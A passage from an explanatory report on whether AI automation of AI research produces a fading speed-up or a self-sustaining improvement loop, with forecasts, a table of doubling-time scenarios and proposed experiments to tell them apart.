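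Todd's dates depend on the remaining work being as easy to hand over as the first 26 percent. It may not be, because in June 2026 Anthropic still found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Cotra's extrapolation depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, which a single year of faster progress can't establish. Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 percent. If the pace of progress has really doubled since then, those numbers look too low.

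An AI that can replace the best researchers would meet the starting condition of most of the models described above. Whether progress then kept accelerating would still depend on the returns to research, the compute available for experiments and the length of training runs.

### Telling a speed-up from a loop that feeds itself

The two look the same at first. Suppose software used to double every eight months, AI cuts that to four, and the company then stops adding chips and people. The table shows three ways the doubling time, in months, could continue.

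| | Before | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that fades | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Borderline case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loop that feeds itself | 8 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2 |

METR's estimate corresponds to the drop from the first column to the second, which is the same in all three rows, so only later doublings can distinguish the rows. Companies also keep adding chips and staff, so even a fading speed-up could look like the bottom row unless someone subtracts the effect of those additions.

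OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute that runs AI for coding probably sped up its research, but moving chips from one use to another is a one-time gain. A company can also get faster by running more AI on more chips, even if the AI has stopped improving. To detect this kind of speed-up, outsiders would need the breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring.

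An experiment could measure the missing part of the threshold. A company could assign its research teams at random to the newest model or the previous one, give them the same compute, and compare how much each group improves the software. On Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, if the newest model is two index points better, the teams using it would have to make roughly a third more progress than the others for the loop to sustain itself. The company could repeat this with each new model to see whether the gain per point is rising.

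A simpler test would give successive models the same older training system, the same chips and the same amount of time, and measure how much each model improves the system. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a system can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing improvements, so higher benchmark scores don't show that it is getting better at this. Anthropic's speed test, in which the speedup rose from 3x to 52x, has this form, but it uses a small program with a fixed goal. The evidence would be much stronger if each new model also found larger improvements to full-scale training, including methods that no person had suggested, and if the models it helped build did even better.
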